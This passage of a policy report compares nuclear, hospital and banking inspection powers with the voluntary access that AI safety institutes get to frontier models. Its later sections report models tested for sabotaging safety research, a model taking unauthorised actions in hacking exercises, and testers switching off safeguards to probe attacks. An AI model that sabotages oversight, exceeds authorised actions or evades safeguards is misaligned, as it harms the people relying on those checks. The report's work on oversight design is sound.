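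GAO found that NRC officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown, but nobody could get that proof while the reactor was running. The NRC had no guidance for the decision and used its rules for amending licences instead. GAO's consultants thought the NRC's estimate of the risk was too low, and even that estimate exceeded the level the agency generally accepted. In 28 years the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, in 1987, after it discovered control room staff asleep on duty.

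The NRC (2004) complained that a draft of GAO's report was unbalanced and did not acknowledge how heavily the agency must rely on companies for complete and accurate information. The second objection has some merit, because FirstEnergy admitted in 2006 that employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. But the deception does not explain why inspectors ignored evidence they could see for themselves.

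### How safety culture entered American oversight

In 1998, before Davis-Besse, the NRC's commissioners chose to have inspectors infer the quality of a company's management from how well its plant ran, rather than assess safety culture directly. This approach can miss poor management because equipment may keep working for years after managers stop taking safety seriously. For over a decade, FirstEnergy had postponed changes that would have made the vessel head easier to inspect, mainly because of their cost. During refuelling, workers removed only as much acid as they had time to before the scheduled restart.

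The NRC made safety culture a condition of reopening the plant. In a November 2003 survey, about 17 per cent of employees and contractors said that management cared more about cost and schedule than about resolving safety and quality problems. The NRC approved the restart in March 2004, after a two-year shutdown that had cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. It required annual independent assessments of the plant's safety culture for five years, and was not satisfied until 2009 that the company had dealt with its organisational problems.

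GAO wanted the NRC to look for early signs of decline at every plant. The NRC replied that this would draw it into managing the plants. It later changed its mind, and GAO welcomed its major initiative on safety culture in a later review. Since 2006, inspectors have recorded the behaviour that contributed to a problem, such as poor decision-making or a failure to act on earlier warnings. If the same cause keeps recurring, the NRC can ask the company to have its culture assessed. At the worst-performing plants, the NRC carries out its own assessment. A 2011 policy statement describes the culture the NRC expects, but companies have no legal duty to follow it.

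Inspectors therefore need a steady supply of recorded problems to detect a cultural one, and they will soon have fewer. In March 2026 the NRC approved changes that, together with others, cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies the cut by the industry's improved performance since 2000 and by how few problems some inspections found. Each plant will keep two resident inspectors, but inspectors will document fewer findings of very low significance. The agency would have classed the leaks at Davis-Besse as such findings for most of the time that they mattered.

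Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the team checking how a plant identifies and fixes its own problems will shrink from four people to two and visit every three years instead of every two, even though this inspection had produced the most findings. It adds that the next generation of reactors may not have resident inspectors.

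Some people inside and outside the agency object. Before the vote, an NRC employee told CNN, "We have found stuff the plants did not find" (carried by the local station KQ2). In September 2026 the commission proposed a broader overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). That month the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter questioning whether the NRC had properly evaluated the combined effect of its changes. It is too early to know whether safety will suffer.

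### Counting nuclear material

IAEA inspectors work under agreements with governments. The standard agreement, INFCIRC/153, dates from the early 1970s and applies to countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Each of these governments accepts checks on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and usually has to pass a law that lets the inspectors into companies' premises.

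Each government tells the IAEA how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare these reports with the plants' records, measure some of the material, and use seals and cameras to see whether anyone has moved it between visits. They want to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" (roughly enough for one bomb, or 8 kilograms for plutonium) before anyone can build a bomb with it. During routine inspections they can go only to agreed points in declared facilities. They give at least 24 hours' notice at facilities with the most sensitive material and a week's notice at others, although they may make some visits unannounced. A government can reject an individual inspector.

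Inspectors working under this system missed a large secret programme to enrich uranium in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to admit inspectors with much wider powers, and they uncovered the programme. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, which the IAEA inspected regularly, but in buildings that were not on its list. Iraq resisted the new inspectors despite their wider powers. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph a convoy carrying enrichment equipment, and a few months later officials held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it would not hand back documents it had found.

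The standard agreement does allow special inspections at other places if the government's information is inadequate. The IAEA tried to use this provision in North Korea in February 1993. Its analysis of samples suggested that the country had produced plutonium more often than it admitted, and the agency asked to visit two sites that it suspected held nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board reported the case to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. The country tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

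In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, to close some of these gaps. A government that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its research on nuclear fuel, its manufacture of key equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. Once on a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. They can take swabs, which may reveal traces of material that someone has removed. The government may restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, as long as they can still check what they came to check. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but no state has to sign one.

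### What could carry over to AI

Model weights are much harder to safeguard than plutonium. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Advanced chips are easier to count, and a large data centre is hard to hide completely, so an international agreement to limit the training of powerful models might be able to use IAEA methods. The agreement would share the weakness of the IAEA's inspections in Iraq if inspectors could visit only the data centres that governments declared. Inspectors also could not learn from counting chips how a company's managers responded to a warning.

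The arrangements for resident inspectors are easier to copy. A frontier developer could give an inspector a private office, a staff pass and an account on its internal systems, and could forbid employees to announce the inspector's arrival. The NRC had about 150 resident inspectors in 2022, and the few companies that train the most capable models would need far fewer. Some members of Congress have proposed placing government evaluators inside AI companies. The access rule would have to cover systems and records as well as premises, because an AI company's work, unlike a reactor, does not stay in one place.

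Residents would also need specialists to call on. The inspectors at Davis-Besse saw the rust every few weeks but did not know what it meant, and people elsewhere in the NRC who might have known did not hear about it. An AI inspector who notices that a monitoring system is flagging fewer incidents may likewise need help telling an improvement from a fault.

The licence is harder to reproduce for AI companies. As with banks, nearly all the duties described here depend on a licence that the regulator can suspend. A government that does not license AI developers would need another way to enforce similar duties.

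### The test case under American plant rules

If the frontier developer held a licence like a reactor's and the inspector worked in its building, the inspector could visit the monitoring team without an appointment, and no one could warn the engineers first. The inspector could speak to them privately, and the regulator could subpoena any who refused. The inspector could read internal messages and minutes that related to the licence, and could probably get the logs easily too. The right to examine the company's licensed activities would arguably cover the model, but the inspector might still need special permission to handle its weights.

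The licence would also make the case easier to prove. A reactor's owner must assess changes to its safety equipment in writing and ask the NRC's permission for the more significant ones. The reactor's licence also limits how long it can run without certain equipment. At Davis-Besse, a six-hour deadline in the plant's shutdown rules took effect whenever both sets of radiation monitors were out of action at the same time. An AI licence could similarly forbid a company to release a model while its monitoring system was below a set standard. The inspector would then have to show only that the system was below that standard, whether or not the engineers had been right about the danger.

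Someone would still have to recognise that the system had become worse. In November 2000 FirstEnergy bypassed part of the radiation monitors at Davis-Besse because acid kept clogging it. According to the NRC task force, the company had not fully evaluated how the bypass would distort the readings. NRC inspectors reviewed the change at the time and recorded no findings.

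## The Care Quality Commission's powers over hospitals

For several years, England's hospital regulators relied mainly on hospitals to report whether they met national standards. That approach lost credibility after a scandal at Stafford Hospital, in the Midlands, where many patients suffered serious neglect between 2005 and 2009.

### Mid Staffordshire and the Francis inquiry

Stafford Hospital belonged to the Mid Staffordshire trust, one of the public bodies that run hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS). Its wards had too few nurses, and some patients lay in soiled bedding or went without help to eat and drink. Receptionists with no clinical training judged how urgently new arrivals in the emergency department needed treatment. The trust's board had cut jobs to save money while it applied for foundation status, which gives a trust more independence from ministers. The trust won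 that status in February 2008.

The Healthcare Commission, the regulator at the time, asked every trust's board to declare each year whether the trust met the government's core standards. It compared the declarations with other information and sent inspectors to a minority of trusts. A board that did not know what was happening on its wards could declare in good faith that its trust met the standards. In March 2008, after complaints from relatives and signs of an unusually high death rate among emergency patients, the Healthcare Commission began a full investigation at Stafford. It published a damning report a year later, shortly before the Care Quality Commission (CQC) replaced it.

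Robert Francis, a barrister, then led a public inquiry into why regulators and other authorities had not acted sooner. In February 2013 he concluded that the board had failed to listen to patients and staff, and that regulators had trusted hospitals' self-assessments too much and shared too little of what they knew. The body that granted foundation status had not known how worried the Healthcare Commission was. Francis recommended that CQC keep inspection at the centre of its work, train specialist hospital inspectors and stop accepting declarations as proof.

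CQC already had the powers of entry it needed. Parliament had passed them in 2008, and the *Care Standards Act 2000* had earlier created similar ones for private hospitals and care homes. The inquiry changed how CQC used its powers. *The effect of external inspections on safety in acute hospitals* (Castro-Avila, Bloor and Thompson, 2019) describes the earlier visits, in which two to five inspectors spent two or three days checking a trust against 28 standards. From 2013 CQC sent larger teams with more clinical experts for longer visits, and rated both individual services and the whole trust. It also tracked more than 150 indicators to decide where to inspect first.

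In 2017 Alex Griffiths and colleagues found that CQC's risk scores, which were based on those indicators, did not predict how inspectors would rate a hospital. A regulator that used AI developers' published test results to choose which of them to inspect might have the same problem.

### Sections 62 to 65

Under section 62 of the *Health and Social Care Act 2008*, an inspector may enter and inspect regulated premises if CQC considers it "necessary or expedient" for any of its functions. This condition is easier to meet than the one for workplace safety inspectors, because a visit that is merely useful can count as expedient. The inspector does not have to suspect bad care, obtain a warrant or give notice.

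Regulated premises include anywhere that a provider carries on a regulated activity, such as surgery, and anywhere that an NHS body owns or controls. The second category covers a trust's headquarters even if no patients go there, which helps inspectors judge its management. Vehicles, such as ambulances, are also covered. The power does not extend to a private home merely because someone receives care in it, so an inspector needs consent to enter a patient's home to watch a nurse treat them. Inspectors must show a document proving their authority if asked. Section 62 does not authorise them to use force.

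Once inside, the inspector has powers under section 63 that include examining how managers run the premises and how staff treat patients, inspecting and copying any documents, taking documents or other items away, taking photographs and making recordings. Unlike a workplace inspector, a CQC inspector can seize things that pose no immediate danger, and only has to consider the seizure necessary or expedient.

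Section 63 gives inspectors a wider power over documents than the 2000 Act does. In its current form, the 2000 Act lets inspectors see records that regulations require a provider to keep. Section 63 covers any documents or records, including medical records, and inspectors can require whoever holds them to produce them at the premises, even if they are kept elsewhere. Messages between staff would therefore count, although no regulation requires anyone to write them. If an AI law covered only the safety records that a developer had to keep, inspectors could miss warnings that engineers sent in messages.

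Inspectors may also use and check any computer connected with the records. According to CQC's *Accessing digital records on site visits*, a provider cannot refuse to open digital records without a valid reason, and must give access promptly enough not to obstruct the inspection. The Act also obliges people to give inspectors the help they need, so a hospital could not hand over a computer and withhold the password.

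An inspector who is a doctor or nurse can examine a patient in private if there is reason to believe the patient is not receiving proper care. The patient must consent, unless incapable of doing so. This lets the regulator check a patient's condition without relying on the hospital's records.

Section 64 separately lets CQC demand information, documents and records by letter, whenever it considers them necessary or expedient to have. AISI has no comparable power. CQC can use section 64 on NHS bodies, registered providers, their managers and a few others, but not on most outside suppliers, such as a software company that sells a hospital its alarm system. An inspector on site might still obtain the supplier's records under section 63, which applies to anyone who holds them.

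CQC can get much of what it wants without a formal demand. The law firm Weightmans tells care providers in *Can the CQC demand information?* that a formal request under section 64 almost certainly means CQC has concerns and is considering enforcement. It recommends getting legal advice early.

### Being interviewed and having to answer

Section 63 lets an inspector interview in private anyone who works at the premises, anyone who manages the service there, and the provider's directors, including every board member of an NHS trust. Only patients have an express right to refuse. Unlike workplace safety law, the section does not let the interviewee bring a companion, so a hospital would find it hard to insist that a manager or lawyer sit in.

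Unlike workplace safety law, section 63 does not expressly require anyone to answer questions. A CQC inspector has a right to hold the interview, and a manager who locked the door or sent the nurses home would commit an obstruction offence. It is less clear whether a nurse who attended but said nothing would commit one. In Rice v Connolly, a 1966 case about the police, the High Court held that a man who refused to answer a constable's questions had not obstructed him, because he had no legal duty to answer. CQC could argue that the duty to give inspectors "assistance" includes answering questions, but a court might hesitate to read such a general word that broadly.

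Section 65 partly fills the gap by allowing ministers to make regulations that require "prescribed persons" to explain documents, information or any other matter that CQC is looking into, at a time and place that CQC chooses. According to the official notes to the *Health and Social Care Act 2008*, the purpose is to discuss concerns with those responsible. The duty applies only to people named in the regulations, so an ordinary nurse would not have to explain anything under section 65 unless the regulations covered her. Weightmans treats it as a duty on providers.

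The four sections also don't stop an employee's answers from being used against her in later proceedings, a protection that workplace witnesses have. A nurse who made a mistake would have some reason to stay silent, and perhaps a right to do so. But the bodies that license doctors and nurses expect them to cooperate with investigations and can end their careers if they don't. Software engineers generally need no licence to work, so a law for AI developers would have to state plainly whether staff must answer and how their answers may be used.

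### How inspectors judge a trust's leadership

CQC asks whether each service is safe, effective, caring, responsive to people's needs and well led. The last question comes closest to addressing safety culture. CQC used to combine its findings into an overall rating for each trust, but it now rates only leadership at that level, according to Healthcare Management's *CQC confirms scrapping of overall trust ratings*. CQC made the change to focus on a trust's leadership and culture and on the services where patients receive care.

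A well-led inspection usually starts with a request for data such as board minutes, complaints, staffing figures and investigations of serious incidents. CQC could base this request on section 64. Inspectors also look at the NHS Staff Survey, which shows whether employees at a trust feel less able to raise concerns than employees elsewhere. According to *The Care Quality Commission* (Green and Jackson, 2020), a guide for lawyers, a provider normally gets two weeks' written notice of a planned inspection, though CQC also makes unannounced visits.

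Inspectors then interview the chair, the chief executive and other directors, usually one at a time. Section 63 gives legal backing to these interviews, which are useful mainly because inspectors can compare the answers. If the medical director names understaffing as the greatest danger to patients and the chief executive doesn't mention it, inspectors learn that the board may not agree on its main risks, even though neither director said so.

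Inspectors also hold focus groups with staff, which nobody has to attend. Castro-Avila and colleagues mention groups for senior staff, and inspectors have often met nurses, junior doctors and porters separately as well. Staff who would never approach an inspector alone may speak once a colleague has described the same problem. However, everyone in the room hears what is said, so the right to a private interview matters more for staff who want to accuse a manager.

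Inspectors can use records to check what people have told them. They might trace one serious incident from the nurse's first report to the investigation and then to the board. If the nurse wrote that the ward was short of staff and the board's summary mentioned only "communication issues", the inspectors can ask who changed the account. An inspector at a frontier developer could trace an engineer's warning in the same way, but would need to be able to enter the premises, question staff and demand documents.

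After the inspection, the trust sees a draft report and has ten days to dispute the evidence. CQC then publishes a rating of outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. The trust cannot appeal against the rating itself. According to Green and Jackson, the trust can ask CQC to review a published rating only if CQC failed to follow its own process, and must otherwise go to an ombudsman or the courts.

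### Registration and the £2,500 fine

The £2,500 maximum fine for obstruction also applies to anyone who withholds a document or refuses to give a required explanation without a reasonable excuse, but that sum is negligible for a large trust. The powers work mainly because all providers of regulated care in England must register with CQC.

Registration gives CQC many ways to respond to a bad inspection. It can require a written plan for improvement, issue a warning notice, or place a trust in special measures, a form of close supervision. It can attach conditions to a registration, such as a limit on how many patients a service may take, and can change them at any time. It can also suspend or cancel the registration. According to Green and Jackson, conditions are among the powers CQC uses more often, and cancellation usually follows long efforts to make a provider improve.

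CQC can urgently impose conditions on a provider's registration, or suspend it, if people may otherwise come to harm. The provider can appeal, but the decision takes effect while the appeal is pending. Regulations made in 2014 also let CQC prosecute providers whose poor care harms patients or exposes them to a risk of harm, and fines for the most serious breaches are unlimited. In October 2017 a court fined Southern Health, a trust in the south of England, £125,000 after a patient fell from a roof.

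CQC could realistically cancel a small care home's registration, but it could hardly close a city's only emergency department, because patients would have nowhere else to go. For a large hospital, the credible threats are special measures, restrictions on particular services, and a published rating that may lead to senior managers losing their jobs. A government that depended on one developer's models for its own work might be just as unwilling to withdraw that developer's licence, and would find it easier to impose conditions on a particular model or use.

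Registered providers also pay fees, which supplied 87 per cent of CQC's £234 million budget in 2018–19. CQC spent 41 per cent of its operating budget on inspection and 35 per cent on monitoring, but only 3 per cent on enforcement.

### Whether inspections make hospitals safer

Castro-Avila and colleagues tried to measure the effect of inspections on acute trusts, which run general hospitals. They could compare trusts because CQC introduced its new inspection method gradually. Between September 2013 and September 2014, CQC inspected 66 acute trusts with the new method and 46 with the old one. It did not inspect another 38, which served as a comparison group.

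The study measured two kinds of harm that depend heavily on nursing: falls that injure patients, and pressure ulcers, which are sores caused by lying still for too long. Hospital staff recorded both on one day each month. The study used figures from April 2012 to June 2016 to estimate how fast the rates were changing before CQC announced an inspection and after the inspection took place. For the uninspected trusts, it divided the figures at November 2013, the busiest month for inspections. The table gives the monthly change in cases per 10,000 patients, so a larger negative number means faster improvement.

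| Trusts | Pressure ulcers, before | Pressure ulcers, after | Falls with harm, before | Falls with harm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | −4.8 | −1.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Old method | −7.0 | −0.5 | −8.0 | −0.5 |
| Not inspected | −7.7 | −2.4 | −2.5 | −0.6 |

Improvement slowed in all three groups, including the trusts that CQC had not visited, so inspection probably did not cause the slowdown. Perhaps the easiest improvements had already been made. But the study found no sign that either inspection method made patients safer by these two measures, even though the new method used far more inspectors.

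It did find one hint that trusts prepare for visits. At trusts facing an old-style inspection, the pressure ulcer rate dropped by about 47 per 10,000 patients after the announcement, which came 16 to 20 weeks before the visit. Trusts facing a new-style inspection showed no clear drop. The researchers suggest that regulators could make oversight less predictable, because organisations that know when and how they will be measured can prepare.

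The study does not show that inspection is useless. CQC did not choose trusts at random but sent the new teams to more of the troubled ones. Of that group, 27 per cent were in special measures, compared with none of the trusts that had old-style inspections. Hospitals reported their own figures, and an inspection may encourage staff to record harm that they would previously have ignored. Falls and pressure ulcers are also poor measures of the quality of surgery or diagnosis. All the trusts knew that CQC could inspect them, so the study could not measure how well they would have behaved without a regulator.

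Another analysis of the same two measures over the same years gave a more favourable result. *Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspections reduce adverse events on acute hospitals* separated 47 trusts that had not been improving before inspection from 96 that had, and reported that inspections reduced harm at the poor performers. This is plausible, since a hospital with obvious problems has more to fix. But some of the change may be chance, because trusts selected for a run of bad figures often have better figures later, whatever the regulator does.

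Interviews give a somewhat more positive picture of inspections than the statistics do. *Review into the operational effectiveness of the Care Quality Commission* (Dash, 2024) summarises a 2018 study by Alliance Manchester Business School and the King's Fund, a health research charity. Providers told the researchers that contact with inspectors could prompt them to reflect on their leadership and culture, but the researchers had difficulty finding a significant effect of inspections and ratings.

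Randomised trials of inspection in other industries provide stronger evidence than any of this work. Nobody could repeat even the hospital study for AI, because there are too few frontier developers to compare.

### A regulator that stopped inspecting

Penelope Dash, a doctor, began her review in May 2024 at the government's request. She spoke to about 300 people and found that CQC had largely stopped doing its main job. Its inspections had fallen from almost 15,800 in 2019–20 to 6,700 in 2023–24. National Health Executive's *Future of the Care Quality Commission determined* reports that some inspectors had never been inside a hospital. After Dash published her interim findings in July 2024, the health secretary, Wes Streeting, declared CQC unfit for purpose.

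The powers in the 2008 Act had not changed. CQC had paused routine inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and then tried to reorganise its teams, replace its computer systems and introduce a new assessment method at about the same time. The new software made it slow to upload evidence. One inspector told Dash that they could inspect far less often than before.

CQC also lost much of its expertise in the reorganisation. It broke up its specialist departments for hospitals, general practice and social care, and put their staff into mixed local teams. When a team was short-staffed, an inspector who knew care homes might have to inspect a mental health service. An NHS England regional director doubted that CQC's teams still had the skills to judge a trust's leadership, and said that officials who had worked with a board for years often viewed it very differently from CQC.

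By July 2024 the average CQC rating was 3.9 years old, and one general hospital still had a rating from June 2014. CQC had never rated about 19 per cent of the places it could inspect. Providers that CQC had told to improve waited an average of 360 days for inspectors to return, up from 142 days in 2015. CQC also combined results from different years' inspections into a single current rating, which Dash thought could not be credible.

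The visits had become narrower. From 2015 to 2019 about nine in ten inspections were comprehensive, but in 2023 fewer than half were. Under the new method, CQC checked an average of 9.2 of its 34 statements describing good care in each assessment. None of the assessments of hospitals and other specialist care completed between December 2023 and July 2024 considered whether staff were caring, although patients at Stafford had suffered from uncaring staff.

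Inspectors, trade unions, senior advisers and some executives told Dash that they had warned about the changes before and during their introduction, and that leaders had gone ahead anyway. More than 125 employees' emails to her gave much the same account. Dash accepted that any large reorganisation meets internal resistance, but found the scale and consistency of these complaints striking. CQC's leaders had apparently not listened to their staff, even though CQC was supposed to judge hospital boards on whether they listened to staff.

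Mike Richards, CQC's first chief inspector of hospitals, reviewed the new assessment method separately. He agreed with Dash and added that CQC had not properly tested its scoring system before using it, in conclusions that CQC (2024) published in October. He called the selection of a few statements for each inspection a "scattergun approach". Richards wanted CQC to inspect whole services at once, under chief inspectors with a background in their sector. He pointed out that CQC had once inspected and rated every hospital, general practice and adult social care service within three years.

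### Recovery since 2024

CQC accepted the main recommendations of both reviews and promised in its response (2024) to appoint at least three chief inspectors. By February 2026 it had four, each leading a specialised department. According to CQC's *Quarterly update* (2026), a letter to the House of Commons health committee, the average time to complete a hospital or mental health assessment fell from 118 working days in August 2025 to 83 in January 2026.

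CQC's volume of work has recovered less than the headline figures suggest. In August 2026, *Rebuilding our regulatory approach and digital services* reported that CQC had completed more than 9,646 assessments across all sectors, ahead of a target of 9,000 by the end of September. If CQC counted from April 2025, as it did in the February letter, it completed about 6,800 a year. That is close to the rate Dash criticised and less than half that of 2019–20, although assessments vary too much in size for an exact comparison.

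CQC also no longer plans to use one assessment method for every kind of provider. It published four draft methods in March 2026 and planned to test them on volunteers from June to October, with an evaluation in November. According to *Piloting, testing and evaluation of new assessment method* (2026), the trial judgments have no legal force and appear alongside ordinary reports. The trials address Richards's complaint about inadequate testing. But when it published *Our initial response to our public consultation*, CQC was still working out how to choose which services to inspect at a trust and how to rate leadership.

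Changes in leadership could slow this work. Richards became CQC's chair after his review and had resigned by February 2026. In July, Civil Service World's *Defra DG Emily Miles to become CQC chief* (2026) reported that Miles, a senior official from the environment department, would take over as chief executive. In November, CQC announced that Toli Onon, chief inspector of hospitals since September 2025, would leave in 2027.

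Hospital leaders still see many of the old problems. TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Rebuilding trust in the CQC* (2026) summarises an NHS Alliance survey in which most trust leaders thought CQC had much left to do. Some said that reports were quicker and better and that relationships with local inspectors were steadier, but these improvements were not yet typical. Trust leaders are not neutral judges of CQC, since it inspects their hospitals, but their complaints about slow reports and inexperienced inspectors don't suggest that they want less scrutiny.

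### The test case in a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses software that monitors patients' pulse, breathing and blood pressure and alerts a doctor when a patient is getting worse. Shortly before a new ward opens, a manager changes the settings so that it sends fewer alerts. Nurses notice and send messages warning about the change, but the hospital opens the ward. As at the AI developer, the change might have been a sensible way to reduce false alarms.

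A CQC inspector could make all four requests in the test case. Under section 62, the inspector could enter the ward and the trust's head office without warning. Under section 63, the inspector could speak to the nurses and directors in private and copy the messages and the board's minutes. The power to demand documents from whoever holds them would probably still apply if the messages were on a nurse's own phone. The inspector could also check how the alarm software worked, read its logs, and take records away if someone seemed likely to delete them.

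The power to check "the operation of" a computer would give an AI inspector a better argument for testing a model than the financial regulators' power to demand information would. A developer could still object that Parliament intended a quick look at a records system, not several days of experiments on a model. A statute for AI would need to settle this explicitly.

The inspector's powers would be weakest in the interviews. The inspector could question the nurses but might not be able to make them answer. The manager who changed the settings would have less excuse for not answering if regulations under section 65 required him to explain the decision.

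If CQC believed that patients might come to harm, it could urgently ban the hospital from admitting anyone to the new ward until the old settings were restored, even before it had settled who was right. The ban would stay in force during an appeal. The supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank and Davis-Besse did not make such a quick decision. CQC would still need to send an inspector who understood hospital alarms well enough to recognise the danger, and in 2024 it could not be sure of having one available.

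## Voluntary access for AI safety institutes since 2023

When governments began testing advanced AI models in 2023, they had no law like the hospital regulator's, so they asked developers for permission. That June, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early or priority access to their models for safety research. On 1 and 2 November he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and launched the institute now called AISI to do the testing.

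### What the companies agreed to

On the summit's second day, a group of governments and leading developers agreed that governments should help to test new models before and after release. Pre-deployment access is permission for an outside body to test a model before the public can use it. The agreement had no legal force and did not specify which version of a model a company would share, how long the testers would have it, or what would happen if they found something dangerous.

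Disputes over these points began within months. In February 2024, the Financial Times reported that developers wanted to know more about AISI's tests, including how long they would take. In April, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything close to pre-deployment access. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, objected to companies having to satisfy every country separately. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very hard to do.

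Anthropic gave the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing the model in June 2024. AISI shared its results with the new US AI Safety Institute under an agreement the two governments had signed that April.

The American institute made its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Both companies promised access to major new models before release, according to Feiner's *OpenAI and Anthropic will share their models with the US government*. The agreements also provided for access after release and for joint research. The British and American institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published both sets of results before the end of the year.

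Britain and the United States renamed their institutes in 2025. In February Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name and told it to concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards and is not a regulator. Neither institute gained any legal power over developers.

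CAISI signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By the summer it was less clear how voluntary the American arrangements were. In early June President Trump signed an executive order that let the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. The order described companies' participation as voluntary, but ten days later the government barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline.

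At the end of the month OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved, but objected that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on Anthropic's models on 30 June. A developer whose product has been offline for two weeks has a strong reason to volunteer for the next review, and AISI has never had comparable power over an American company.

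### What access has included

Institutes' reports and developers' system cards show that access has varied considerably. Companies publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it.

Testers usually work on a snapshot, a copy of the model that the developer saved before finishing it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) used pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 to test whether the models would sabotage safety research. Sometimes a company also supplies a later version. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version completed it in six of ten about a month later. A company may keep changing a model after testing ends, so the public can receive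 a version that no institute has seen.

The time allowed for testing is often short. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, after allowing months for earlier ones. Even the 30 days in the American order may be too few to reveal behaviour that develops over long use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's admission that the model's most worrying behaviour appeared only after employees had begun using it. Anthropic had reviewed the model for 24 hours before allowing wider internal use. Pre-deployment tests take place before the public release, but a company's own staff may already have relied on the model for weeks.

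Testers also need to switch safeguards off, because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to help someone who defeats its safeguards. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI had a version of Mythos 5 without safety filters for tests in July 2026. Over four days, AISI ran 122 attempts at hacking exercises with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the attempts.

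In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given AISI and CAISI versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. Testers could see the scores that Anthropic's filters assigned to each message, which helped them work out why an attack had succeeded. OpenAI let AISI read the written reasoning of the system that monitored its models for dangerous requests. Both companies shared some internal guidance about their safeguards, and Anthropic's included known vulnerabilities. The companies chose which documents to share. These were technical, and none of them would show how managers had responded to a warning.

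In 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, internal data and documents so that it could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic removed confidential passages from the published report and would not show them to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, explained in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) that the missing material could help competitors. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

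The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day, 4 December. In his letter on *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, since fear of publication was no reason to refuse one. Bank examiners already read sensitive documents in confidence, but banks must hand them over.

AISI has published many of its results, including some that embarrassed the companies whose models it tested, but CAISI has less freedom to publish. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models and to circulate them inside the government. The administration then also kept its testing framework secret. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under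 wraps* (2026), only participating companies would receive the details, and it was unclear which "trusted partners" would see new models early.

### What the institutes cannot demand

Neither AISI nor CAISI has a legal right to:

- enter a developer's premises;
- interview its staff, or require them to answer;
- read internal messages, minutes or incident reports, or order the company to keep them;
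- obtain a model or its logs, before or after release.

A company that refuses an AI safety institute's request for voluntary access commits no obstruction offence, and no court can order it to comply. Refusing may still damage its reputation or its relations with ministers.

In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, compared the present with the Industrial Revolution. He argued in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) that Parliament's early factory laws achieved little until 1833, when Britain appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concluded that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws, and he praised AISI's more than one hundred technical specialists. But the 1833 Act also let the inspectors enter a working factory and question the people in it, and AISI's specialists can do neither without an invitation.

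Some authorities elsewhere have stronger rights. The European Union's AI Office belongs to the same international network as AISI and CAISI, but it also has legal powers to enforce the EU AI Act. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, lets the science ministry send officials into an AI company's offices to inspect its records if the ministry suspects certain breaches. The country's AI safety institute does not have this power.

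An official body without such powers may have to wait for access. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026, after months of talks and after Anthropic had released a successor, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

### The interruption of autumn 2026

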